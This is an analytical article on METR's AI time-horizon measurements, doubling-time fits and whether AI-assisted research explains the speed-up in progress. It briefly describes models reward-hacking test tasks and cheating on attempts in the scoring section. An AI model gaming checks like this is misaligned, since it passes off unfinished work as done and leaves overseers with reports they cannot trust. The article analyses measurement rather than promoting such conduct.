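# Shortening doubling times in AI task horizons and whether they show AI speeding up its own development

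## Time horizons, doubling times and the feedback question

An AI model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced the measure in March 2025. By METR's measurements, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months from 2019, and about every four months from 2024. Some researchers suspect that the shorter doubling time is an early sign of AI helping to build better AI. Others attribute it to the tasks METR chose, or to a new way of training models that spread from late 2024.

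METR is interested in the question because it worries about safety. David Rein, a researcher there, said in episode 47 of AXRP, a podcast on AI risk, that very fast progress could concentrate power in one organisation, and could also produce models that developers can no longer control with their tests and supervision.

### Estimating a time horizon

A benchmark, meaning a fixed set of test tasks, is a poor way to track AI progress over many years. Models soon reach the top score, and their scores on the harder benchmark that replaces it cannot be compared with the old ones. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that no existing benchmark was both easy enough to register GPT-2, a 2019 model that could barely write a coherent paragraph, and hard enough to challenge the best models of 2025. Measuring tasks by how long they take a person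 avoids this problem because any task can be placed on the same scale.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) places 170 tasks on that scale. The shortest 66, such as picking out the file most likely to contain a password, take one to thirty seconds. Another 97 take from about a minute to around thirty hours; one, writing a script that converts data from one format to another, takes 56 minutes. The remaining seven are machine-learning research problems that take eight hours each. METR later named this set TH1, enlarged it as TH1.1 in January 2026 and reported on longer tasks, TH2, that November.

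To estimate time horizons, METR first measured how long tasks take people. It paid professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the longer tasks while being timed, and its own staff timed the very short ones. Each timed attempt is called a human baseline, and Kwa and colleagues had more than 800 of them, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so one slow person has less effect on the result than with an ordinary average. If three people take one hour, one hour and eight hours, the ordinary average is 3.3 hours and the geometric mean is 2. For 21 tasks, METR's researchers estimated the length themselves.

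Leaving out the failures is debatable. Rein defends it on the grounds that people fail for reasons that have little to do with difficulty, such as boredom or never having used a particular tool. His interviewer, Daniel Filan, worried that timing only the people who can do a task may hide how hard it is, since someone who knows how to solve a simple differential equation may do it as quickly as someone else multiplies two-digit numbers. Rein answered that this is partly intentional. Models already answer questions that demand years of study but fail at mundane tasks, and METR wants to factor out expertise and get closer to measuring the ability to complete a long piece of work.

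The model then attempts the same tasks, about eight times each in the original study, inside a scaffold: software that lets it run commands and see the results. METR marks each run as a success or a failure and fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here p is the predicted chance of success, t is the task's human time, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) converts any number to one between 0 and 1. The fit estimates h and β for each model. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% time horizon is the task length at which the same curve gives an 80% chance of success, and it is always shorter. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strongest model in the original study, the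 80% horizon was 15 minutes and the 50% horizon was 59 minutes. With natural logarithms, these figures imply a β of about 1, which gives a 20% chance of success on a task four times as long as the 50% horizon.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours, which AI agents usually finish several times faster. The model does not have an even chance of success on every such task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are for people new to the project, such as freelance contractors, and nearly all the tasks are self-contained software work with a result that a program can check.

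### From horizons to doubling times

Suppose the frontier horizon, that of the best model available, grows from H1 to H2 over a period t. The number of doublings in that period is ln(H2/H1) / ln 2, and dividing t by it gives the doubling time:

doubling time = t × ln 2 / ln(H2/H1)

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists a horizon of 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, and three hours for GPT-5, released in August 2025. That is a 4.5-fold rise in eight months, or a doubling time of about 3.7 months.

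If the time horizon doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/d) in a year. A doubling time of seven months gives growth of about 3.3x a year, and four months gives 8x. Going from a one-hour horizon to a working month, which Kwa and colleagues set at 167 hours, takes 7.4 doublings. That is a little over four years at the slower rate and about two and a half at the faster one.

The formula uses only the ratio of the two horizons, so an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor cancels out. This limits what some criticisms of METR can show about the speed-up. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the tasks are contrived and that the sample of humans is small and biased. If he is right, a horizon of three hours may mean much less than it seems to, but the doubling time is wrong only if the distortion differs between short and long tasks, or between older and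 newer models.

Noise is a more immediate problem. Lee notes that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. Measured from GPT-5's three hours six months earlier, the doubling time is three months using the central estimate, eight using the bottom of the interval and 1.3 using the top. METR therefore fits a line through the horizons of many models instead of comparing two. It trusts the slope of that line more than any single point, because a batch of unusually easy or hard tasks tends to shift all the models together. But the test suite is running short of tasks long enough to measure the newest models. METR warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with TH1.1, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also describes a worsening measurement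 problem.

METR plots its trend on a logarithmic chart, where equal steps up the vertical axis multiply the horizon by the same factor. Steady exponential growth appears as a straight line because every doubling adds the same height and takes the same time. The slope is one divided by the doubling time. A straight line may still need a cause, but that cause can be constant. Rein points out that the money and computing power going into training may also have grown exponentially, which might be enough on its own to explain the line.

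An upward bend means that the growth rate has risen, so something must have changed. The line may bend once and then run straight at a steeper slope, or it may keep curving upward. If it keeps curving, growth is superexponential, meaning each doubling takes less time than the one before. The two patterns are hard to tell apart with few models on the chart. In September 2025, Rein guessed with very low confidence that the line had bent once, to a steady doubling time of four months. He called it "pretty sketchy" to fit separate lines to ten or fifteen points.

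The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), built by the research group Epoch AI, is a second measure of progress. It combines results from many benchmarks into a single score for each model, so it does not top out when one benchmark does and can track models over a longer period. ECI points behave roughly like the logarithm of a horizon, because a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between its ECI and the benchmark's difficulty, much as success in METR's formula depends on the gap between log h and log t. Each extra point therefore multiplies the horizon by a roughly fixed factor, and a steady gain in points per year corresponds to a steady doubling time. The match is loose, since the ECI also covers subjects far from software.

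### What a feedback loop would mean

Rein describes AI progress as the product of computing power, data, money and skilled labour. AI can now supply some of the labour. A model writes the code for an experiment, runs it and sorts the results, so researchers get through more experiments in a month. This creates a feedback loop in which the next model arrives sooner or turns out better, and can take over more of the work on its successor.

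*When AI builds itself* describes how far Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, thinks it has come in automating AI development. Its staff wrote code by hand until 2023, then used short snippets from chatbots, then let coding agents edit whole files. Agents now run code and delegate hours of work to other agents. "Closing the loop", in which models build and train their successors, is still in the future, with no date given.

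Discussions of feedback often run together four claims that need different evidence.

1. **A loop exists.** AI raises the output of AI researchers, and some of that output goes into better models. Even a gain of 2% would be enough. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, made this claim in November 2026: ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) carries his statement that AI is speeding up the company's research, though it is hard to say by how much.
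2. **Progress has sped up because of the loop.** This takes a measured acceleration and a reason to credit AI with it. A loop can operate while the trend stays straight, if research gets harder as fast as AI gets more helpful. A bend can also have some other cause.
3. **The speed-up sustains itself.** Progress would keep accelerating even if human labour, training compute and other outside inputs stopped growing. Economists have a formal condition for this, which turns on whether better AI raises research output faster than further improvements become harder to find.
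4. **Capability explodes.** Self-sustaining acceleration would carry AI far past human ability in a short time. It might not, if the process ran slowly or soon reached a ceiling.

Someone can accept the first two claims and reject the others. Rein allows that a shortage of computing power or data could hold back progress even if research labour grew by several orders of magnitude. Such a bottleneck would count heavily against an explosion but would be little evidence about whether AI has helped so far.

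People use "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) for anything from AI-assisted to fully automated development, which blurs these distinctions. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* uses it in the strict sense of a system that designs and develops its own successor with no human involvement. AI could substantially accelerate development before full automation, and METR (2026) objected in its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that the company's argument missed this possibility. Conversely, a fully automated laboratory might not be very fast if it had too few chips.

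Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. That period may lie in the future, whereas a doubling time describes a trend in models people have already tested. A short doubling time today could still be followed by a slow takeoff if progress stalls near the human level.

### Three explanations for two speed-ups

Of the three explanations, task composition gives the least reason to think AI progress has sped up. A horizon depends on which tasks the set includes at each length. If the long tasks are mostly verifiable ones, such as code that must pass tests, and models are unusually good at those, horizons will rise quickly once models reach tasks of that length, even if ability at other work grows no faster than before. Errors in the human times can also exaggerate growth. If the listed times for easy tasks are half what people need, weak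 models get horizons half as long as they should. Growth from weak models to strong ones then appears one doubling larger than it was, and the estimated doubling time is too short. Kwa and colleagues suspect a distortion of this kind in the horizons they calculated from SWE-bench Verified, a separate coding benchmark.

Another explanation is that the acceleration is real and comes from reasoning models. Developers train these models to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, using reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. People could have invented and scaled up this method without help from AI, and its effect could wear off. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* notes that if growth comes from scaling up reinforcement learning, it depends on how long developers can keep doing so. The post also describes a scenario in which the seven-month trend returns in 2027.

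AI-assisted research is the explanation that involves feedback. If it is correct, the speed-up should grow as models improve and be greatest at companies that give their researchers the strongest models and the most computing power to run them. This explanation can also overlap with the reasoning-model one, since AI could help write the tasks developers use to train reasoning models.

Other explanations are possible. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considered why the ECI of Anthropic's models jumped suddenly in early 2026. He suggested that the company might have been catching up with rivals, that it might have used an unusually large amount of computing power for one training run, or that models might have learned general skills for working as agents. He also considered a feedback loop, but doubted that it explained the jump.

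Which explanation is plausible depends on which speed-up is being explained. The 2024 speed-up appears in public models from several companies, and outsiders can refit the trend and dispute the data. The best models of that year had horizons well under an hour, which makes it harder to believe that they were doing much of the research.

The other speed-up dates from October 2025, and the evidence for it comes from inside Anthropic. METR investigated the company for 11 weeks and published its findings on 5 November 2026. METR's main measure was the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI, which also covers unreleased models. By that measure, progress since October 2025 was about 1.9 times as fast as before. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's overall judgement, which uses March 2024 to October 2025 as its baseline. Most of that period falls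 after the 2024 speed-up had begun, so the later acceleration would come on top of the earlier one. If AECI points tracked horizons exactly, a doubling time of four months would fall to about two.

Reasoning models were already in use before October 2025, so their arrival alone cannot explain a further acceleration after that date, though a faster expansion of their training might. Outsiders cannot easily check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

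## What the published trend lines show

In METR's first paper on task horizons, published in March 2025, Kwa and colleagues reported that the frontier horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and that the trend "may have accelerated in 2024". They tested only 13 models. Because GPT-2, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 all came out before 2024, the evidence for a possible speed-up that year came from at most nine models. The latest was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025.

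Another result in the same paper makes the claim look weaker. When Kwa and colleagues excluded tasks that take people less than a minute, they found that the growth rate from 2023 to 2025 was within 11% of the rate for the whole period. If progress did speed up in 2024, the trend from 2023 barely reflected it. METR has since added newer models and longer tasks, but the estimated doubling time still depends heavily on the starting year.

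### Three fits to one series

METR refitted the trend in January 2026, when Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest horizon. The table gives doubling times on the original tasks and on the enlarged set (TH1.1), with METR's confidence intervals in brackets where available. The last column converts the TH1.1 doubling times into growth per year.

| Models released since | Doubling time, TH1 | Doubling time, TH1.1 | Growth per year, TH1.1 |
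|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days | 3.6x |
| 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) | 6.9x |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17x |

METR rounds 196 days, about six and a half months, up to seven months. It did not retest pre-2023 models, so the first TH1.1 figure reuses their TH1 horizons. Some of the difference between the two columns comes from the change of tasks. METR corrected another mistake in March 2026, so the January figures are not final.

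A forecast depends heavily on which row it uses, since a 17-fold rise in a year is nearly five times as large as a 3.6-fold rise. The rows share data, because every model in the 2024 fit is also in the other two. If growth changed abruptly at the start of 2024, the 2023 fit would mix one slow year with two fast ones and give a doubling time between the slow and fast values. The 131-day figure is therefore compatible with a speed-up in 2024 and is not evidence that one began in 2023.

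The long fit can miss a bend for a similar reason. Its slope depends mostly on the models at the two ends, GPT-2 in 2019 and the latest ones in 2025. If the models in the middle fall below the line, its slope hardly changes, but it fits the points less well. This seems to have happened in January, when METR's estimates for GPT-4 fell and those for the newest models rose. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but the straight line fitted slightly less well.

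The evidence that growth since 2023 has been faster than the long-run rate was weak on the original tasks, because the confidence interval for the doubling time of models since 2023 ran from 129 to 211 days, which includes the long-run figure of 196 days. The evidence is stronger on TH1.1, where the interval runs from 107 to 161 days and excludes that figure. METR published no interval for the fit since 2024, which gives by far the fastest growth.

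METR calculates these intervals by repeatedly resampling its tasks and the attempts at each task, which indicates how far the result might move with a different set of tasks. The intervals do not account for chance in which models companies released, when they released them and which ones METR had time to test. METR measured 14 models with TH1.1, and 11 of them set a record. At least one of the 11 was a version of GPT-4 from 2023, so the trend since 2024 rests on at most ten record-setting models. If a company had released one strong model three months later, the line through those points would have changed.

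### Changing the endpoints

The doubling time calculated from METR's January table depends heavily on the start and end dates. GPT-4 came out on 14 March 2023 with a horizon of 3.5 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed 713 days later with 60 minutes. That 17-fold increase is 4.1 doublings, or one every 174 days. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes after another 273 days, which is 2.4 doublings, or one every 113 days.

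On these three models, progress looks much faster from early 2025. Other pairs from the same table give different answers:

| From | To | Days between | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 (3.5 min) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 (60 min) | 713 | 17x | 174 days |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version (3.6 min) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 476 | 17x | 117 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-5, August 2025 (214 min) | 164 | 3.6x | 89 days |
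| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 (320 min) | 273 | 5.3x | 113 days |
| o3, April 2025 (121 min) | Claude Opus 4.5 | 222 | 2.6x | 158 days |
| GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 109 | 1.5x | 188 days |

OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4 in November 2023, nearly eight months after the first, with almost the same horizon. If the calculation starts from the new version, the doubling time up to Claude 3.7 Sonnet falls to 117 days, about the same as the 113-day doubling time that followed, and the acceleration in 2025 nearly disappears. The last row could even suggest that progress had slowed to its old rate by the end of 2025. But two models are too few to establish that, or to establish the 89-day doubling time from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to GPT-5.

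The flat stretch lasted beyond 2023. On the new tasks, METR estimated a horizon of 5 minutes for GPT-4o, released in May 2024, so the horizon went through only about half a doubling between March 2023 and May 2024. It then doubled six times in the 18 months from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.5, or once every 93 days, close to METR's fitted figure of 89. A trend line that starts in 2024 begins near the end of a lull, and may be steep partly because progress was recovering from it.

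Recovery probably explains only part of the faster growth. Across both stretches, from the first GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, the doubling time was 151 days, still well below 196. At the 196-day rate, the frontier would have reached about 113 minutes by November 2025. Claude Opus 4.5's estimate of 320 minutes put it one and a half doublings ahead. So growth does seem to have sped up relative to the long-run trend, but by less than the 89-day figure suggests. The lull itself is also uncertain, because the interval for GPT-4o ran from 3 to 10 minutes. If the true value was 10, the horizon grew at a more ordinary pace before May 2024 and then doubled every 112 days.

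Wide intervals for the later models also make the doubling time uncertain. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was 170 to 729 minutes. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet fixed at 60 minutes, the doubling time between the two models could be anywhere from 76 to 182 days, and the upper end is longer than the earlier doubling time of 174 days. This range somewhat overstates the uncertainty because the two models' estimates share part of their error, but it is still wide for a comparison that people use to judge whether AI progress has changed speed.

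### Dating the bend

In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025), a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, estimated a doubling time of about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. These estimates place most of the speedup in 2025, later than METR's fits suggest. He had thought that horizons might reach eight hours by August 2025 if companies greatly scaled up reinforcement learning, but they had reached a little over two. He judged that progress was somewhat, but not much, faster than the historical rate.

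METR's fit since 2024 gave a doubling time of 109 days on the same original tasks. This differs from Greenblatt's estimate partly because Greenblatt treated 2024 as a separate year, while METR fitted a single line through 2024 and 2025, so the fast growth of 2025 lowered the doubling time for the whole period. METR also had several newer models by then. Neither estimate is precise enough to date the change to a particular month, and with so few models even the year is uncertain.

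Epoch AI finds a clearer acceleration in several measures of capability, at about the time reasoning models appeared in 2024. METR, by contrast, described the growth in its own series over 2025 as consistent with historical trends in the January update that introduced the 89-day figure.

The data are also too thin to establish the shape of the curve. METR fitted a straight line, an exponential and a hyperbola to the time horizons of models from early 2019 to March 2025. A hyperbola is an extreme case of superexponential growth, in which doubling times shrink so quickly that the curve reaches infinity on a finite date. According to METR, the exponential fitted much better than either alternative, which is some evidence against continuous acceleration up to March 2025. But the comparison leaves out models from the following months, which contribute much of the apparent speed-up, and it did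 not include an exponential whose growth rate changes once.

A change in 2024 is easier to detect than a further change in 2026. Over two years, a horizon that doubles every seven months grows about 11-fold, while one that doubles every four months grows 64-fold. That roughly sixfold gap is large enough to see despite a lot of noise. If the doubling time then falls from four months to three, the horizon grows 16-fold in a year instead of eightfold, ending up twice as long as it otherwise would. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 is wider than that twofold gap, spanning more than a factor of four, and its interval for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's next record-setter, spans a factor of about 12.

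### What happened in 2026

Horizons kept growing at the faster rate in 2026, with no clear further shortening of the doubling time. The best evidence that the faster rate persisted is a forecast that proved wrong within weeks. On 14 January, Ajeya Cotra predicted the frontier 50% horizon at the end of the year. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, but she raised her central guess to 24 hours because recent growth might have been faster. Her 20th percentile was about 15 hours and her 80th percentile was about 40.

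Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February, and METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours. Cotra (2026) concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecasts for software work already looked much too conservative. Her extrapolation of the long-run trend did not reach 20 hours until after December, but frontier models had covered much of the distance to 20 hours in the first two months of the year. A forecast like this is a useful test because nobody can choose the endpoints after seeing the results.

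That single result does not establish a new, faster trend. The central estimates for Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 give a doubling time of about two months, but the interval for Opus 4.6 starts at 5.3 hours, the central estimate for Opus 4.5, so METR's data are consistent with no growth. The old trend predicted just under seven hours for February and a four-month doubling time predicted about eight, both well inside the interval. Cotra, who had joined METR, did not take the 12 hours literally, because the test had few very long tasks and METR had estimated rather than measured the human times for many of them. Lee thought the apparent acceleration of those months could be real or a statistical artifact.

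Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's next record-setting model, was even harder to place. METR added it to the chart on 8 May, with the warning about estimates above 16 hours. Its 80% horizon is more informative because it is shorter and stays within the range of the tasks. The writer Ramez Naam puts it at four hours in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was 15 minutes in METR's original study. The horizon therefore doubled four times in a little over a year, or once every three to three and a half months, though the test changed in between. This pace fits well with a single fast rate since 2024.

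Three organisations reported slightly longer doubling times in the spring. The UK government's AI Security Institute put the doubling time of METR's 80% horizon at 4.2 months in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026). Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave 4 to 4.5 months in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and Anthropic gave roughly four months in *When AI builds itself*. These figures deserve less weight than three independent measurements would, because they draw largely on the same METR tests.

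METR's own chart then gained no new entries for months. In August its latest entry was still Claude Mythos Preview, and it listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without horizons. METR says that it lacks the capacity to test every notable release and that readers should not treat the chart as a complete record of the strongest models. Such gaps make it harder to tell when any change happened, because a missing model may have been the first to reach a given horizon.

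The 20 November update added the longer tasks of TH2. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises MIT Technology Review's coverage, says some capabilities are still growing exponentially but results are weaker on tasks that require judgment. It gives the earlier plot's doubling time as four months, which fits the recent years of that plot but not the whole series since 2019.

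Kinniment and colleagues reported a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months (about 110 days) across TH1.1 and TH2. This is between the January figures for models since 2023 and since 2024, and a little shorter than the four months that other organisations found in the spring. If each doubling had come sooner than the last throughout 2026, the newer figure should be below 89 days. The comparison is rough, because METR changed the tasks as well as adding models, but it does not support a steadily shrinking doubling time.

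A much larger change should be easier to rule out, but not with TH1.1, because the time horizons to be compared are far above 16 hours. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 5.3 hours in November 2025. A year later, a four-month doubling time would give about 43 hours, and a two-month doubling time would give about 340 hours, or two working months.

One indirect estimate supports the slower path. Naam reports that among the models METR has tested, a gain of about five ECI points went with a doubling of the 80% horizon. Similar conversions can provide estimates for models that METR has not measured. Using Anthropic's AECI, Benjamin Todd estimated that the strongest available models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. If these are 50% horizons, they are close to the 43 hours that a constant four-month doubling time predicts and far below the 340 hours on the faster path.

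I would be wary of putting much weight on this.

The conversion assumes that the relation between index points and horizons holds well beyond the range in which METR measured it, and no one tested the models directly on 40-hour tasks.

The estimate is compatible with the separate speed-up inside Anthropic since October 2025 if Anthropic began behind its rivals. Naam argues that much of the company's acceleration came from catching up with the frontier. A company can double its own pace by catching up without doubling the rate at which the best model from any company improves.

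Unreleased models also complicate the comparison. thezvi accepts that a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview, with progress otherwise continuing at its previous rate, could explain the results from public models alone. Such a jump would steepen any line fitted across it, even if growth were equally fast before and after. He argues that this explanation fails once Anthropic's internal models are included. METR could draw on those models for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but it publishes time horizons only for models that are already public. A speed-up that began inside one company in late 2025 could therefore take months to appear in the horizon series.

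## How the choice of tasks and scoring affects the doubling time

When METR replaced its TH1 test with TH1.1 in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time for models released since 2024 fell by nearly a fifth, from 109 days to 89. The two estimates covered mostly the same models, so the drop came from the change in the test, not from a change in what the models could do. This raises the question of whether the test also produced the rest of the speed-up.

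### From TH1 to TH1.1

METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53 others by rewriting the task, revising the figure for how long it takes people, or both. The faulty tasks generally had confusing descriptions or scoring errors, or were easy to reward-hack (a model could satisfy the scoring program without doing the work). The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

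Adding tasks can change a model's horizon even if the new tasks take humans about as long as the old ones. Suppose a weak model solves half of the five-minute tasks, and METR adds several five-minute tasks that happen to be harder for AI. The model now solves fewer than half, and its horizon drops below five minutes. If METR also adds eight-hour tasks that are easier for AI than the old ones, a strong model's horizon rises. The measured doubling time between the two models is then shorter.

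The revision lowered the estimated horizons of the March 2023 version of GPT-4 by 35% and the November 2023 version by 57%, while raising those of GPT-5 by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5 by 11%. From the first GPT-4 to GPT-5, the doubling time is 188 days using the old estimates and 148 using the new ones. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, since it had no rigid rule for selecting them.

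The two GPT-4 versions came out in 2023, so they affect the fit since 2023 but not the one since 2024. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, has more influence on the later fit. Its horizon was 9.2 minutes in the old setup and is 5 minutes in the new one. The doubling time calculated from GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5 alone drops from 113 days in the old setup to 93 in the new one, almost the same change as in METR's full fit. Most of that drop comes from GPT-4o's shorter horizon.

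METR also switched the software that runs the tests from its own Vivaria to Inspect, a framework developed by the UK AI Security Institute. GPT-4o's horizon fell to about 6 minutes with either the new tasks or the new software alone, and to 5 with both. METR found that GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria, perhaps because its prompts suited them. But across all the models, METR attributes most of the change in horizons to the new tasks and to chance variation between runs.

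The revision of TH1 accounts for only 20 of the 107 days between the long-run doubling time of 196 days and the 89-day figure. The other 87 days of shortening already appeared on TH1. The test could still have caused some of that shortening, because TH1 may have had biases that carried over into the revised version.

### The March 2026 correction and other scoring choices

METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting on 3 March 2026, and Alexander Barry explained it later that month in a research note for METR (2026). The fitting procedure penalized steep success curves, which made every curve somewhat too shallow. Most of the test tasks are shorter than a strong model's horizon, and a shallower curve through those results falls to 50% at a longer task length. The penalty therefore raised the estimated horizons of strong models. It tended to lower those of weak models, so it exaggerated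 the growth in horizons from weak models to strong ones.

The correction reduced recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling. If Claude Opus 4.5's horizon fell by the full 20% and GPT-4o's did not change, the doubling time between them would rise from 93 days to 98.

Barry then tried other defensible ways of analysing the data, and most of them reduced the newest models' 50% horizons. METR's logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there make the whole curve shallower. When Barry counted Claude Opus 4.6 as succeeding at every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. Other curve shapes lowered recent models' horizons by up to 35%.

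Removing the 15% of tasks that are publicly available barely changed most models' horizons, but it cut Claude Opus 4.6's by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. A handful of machine-learning research problems accounted for nearly all of that drop. Opus 4.6 succeeded on every attempt at one of them, which Claude Opus 4.5 had always failed. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and Barry suspects that the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect one model's result.

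The doubling time is less sensitive to the choice of curve. In *Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons*, guyko81 fitted alternative curves to data from 18 models and found doubling times of 111 to 121 days for the 80% horizon, and about 130 days for a measure that uses the whole success curve. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, also gives a doubling time of about four months. He found that four different trend shapes fit the TH1.1 data equally well but give very different forecasts.

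METR gives three time-horizon estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 OpenAI model, depending on how it scores attempts in which the model cheated. Even a modest amount of cheating can make such estimates differ widely. Suppose that on 16-hour tasks a model succeeds honestly in 40% of attempts, cheats in 20% and fails in the other 40%. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if it counts as success and 50% if those attempts are excluded. With a success curve about as steep as Claude Opus 4.6's, the corresponding time horizons would be roughly 8, 31 and 16 hours.

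A fourfold range in one model's score is two doublings, or about eight months of progress at the recent rate. Cheating could distort the slope if newer models do it more often and some of it is counted as success. But GPT-5.6 Sol came out long after the 2024 speed-up, so uncertainty about its score makes the 2026 trend harder to read without affecting the evidence for the earlier change.

### A flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

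METR's method assumes that every doubling of a task's human time makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Two statisticians at UC Berkeley, Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption using METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models. They fitted success curves of the form

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × f(log₂ t)

where p is the chance of success, t is the task's human time, α is the ability of the AI model and β is a slope that all the models share. The function f converts human time into difficulty. In METR's method f is a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian replaced it with a spline, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces, and required only that difficulty never fall as tasks get longer.

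Their fuller version uses item-response theory, a family of methods from educational testing that estimates test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty together. Each task has its own difficulty, which can differ from what f predicts for its length, and groups of similar tasks can be unusually hard or easy. The method also accounts for the tendency of repeated attempts by one model at one task to have the same result. In 83% of these sets of attempts, all succeed or all fail, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the attempts were independent. Eight attempts at one task therefore provide much less information than eight attempts at different tasks.

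To check whether the extra flexibility was worthwhile, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted the results in each group from curves fitted to the other four. They compared both versions with a straight-line method that predicted better than METR's published one on 11 of 12 scores. Both versions did better than the straight-line method on all 12, although for most individual models the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise. Much of the improvement came from GPT-4-era models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the methods gave nearly the same results.

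The fitted curve is close to straight except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is almost flat, meaning that longer tasks in that range are hardly more difficult for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and look equally large on METR's chart.

*BRIDGE* (2026) also estimated the difficulty of METR's tasks with item-response theory, and found that a straight line relating difficulty to the logarithm of human time fits well, with an R² of 0.81. The two results seem to conflict but are compatible, because METR's tasks run from a second to about 30 hours, and a straight line can fit that whole range well while missing a short flat stretch in the middle.

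Frontier models crossed the flat range, where extra task length adds little difficulty, in 2024. Time horizons rose from 5 minutes for GPT-4o in May to the 40 minutes Lee gives for o1 in December. Nearly all of those three doublings in seven months fell within the flat range, so the rapid rise looks very much like an effect of the measurement scale.

Suppose a model succeeds at 45% of tasks throughout the flat range, and its successor at 55%. If the 50% horizon were read directly from these success rates, it would jump from under 2 minutes to over 30, at least a 15-fold increase for a small gain in ability. With a straight-line fit and a β of about 1, as for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the same gain would multiply the horizon by only 1.5.

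METR plots horizons from straight-line fits, so each model's horizon depends on its success at tasks of every length. This spreads the effect of the flat range over the whole scale. Nguyen and Fithian compared METR's published horizons with their own estimates of ability, the α values, which are not converted into human time. After a simple rescaling, the two series were almost identical, with an R² of 0.996. If the logarithms of the horizons have a standard deviation of four doublings, the typical mismatch is about a quarter of a doubling.

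The flat range probably did not create the bend in METR's chart, because the estimates of ability bend in nearly the same way. A more accurate conversion into minutes would, if anything, make the 2024 jump more abrupt. Nguyen and Fithian did not use release dates in their fits and do not dispute the exponential growth. Their result casts more doubt on the chart's units, since a value of 5 or 15 minutes may not be the length of task that the model completes half the time.

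Growth after models left the flat range supports the same conclusion. The horizon doubled three times in just under a year, from 40 minutes for o1 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, or once every 118 days. Reducing Claude Opus 4.5's horizon by the full 20% for the March correction raises the doubling time to 132 days. This comparison uses only two models, but the flat range cannot have affected it much, and both doubling times are well below 196 days.

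The scale may not stay straight above 30 hours, where TH1.1 ends. Nguyen and Fithian warn that longer tasks could bring new flat or steep stretches. This is a reason for caution about the doubling time of roughly 3.6 months that Kinniment and colleagues obtained by adding TH2's longer tasks.

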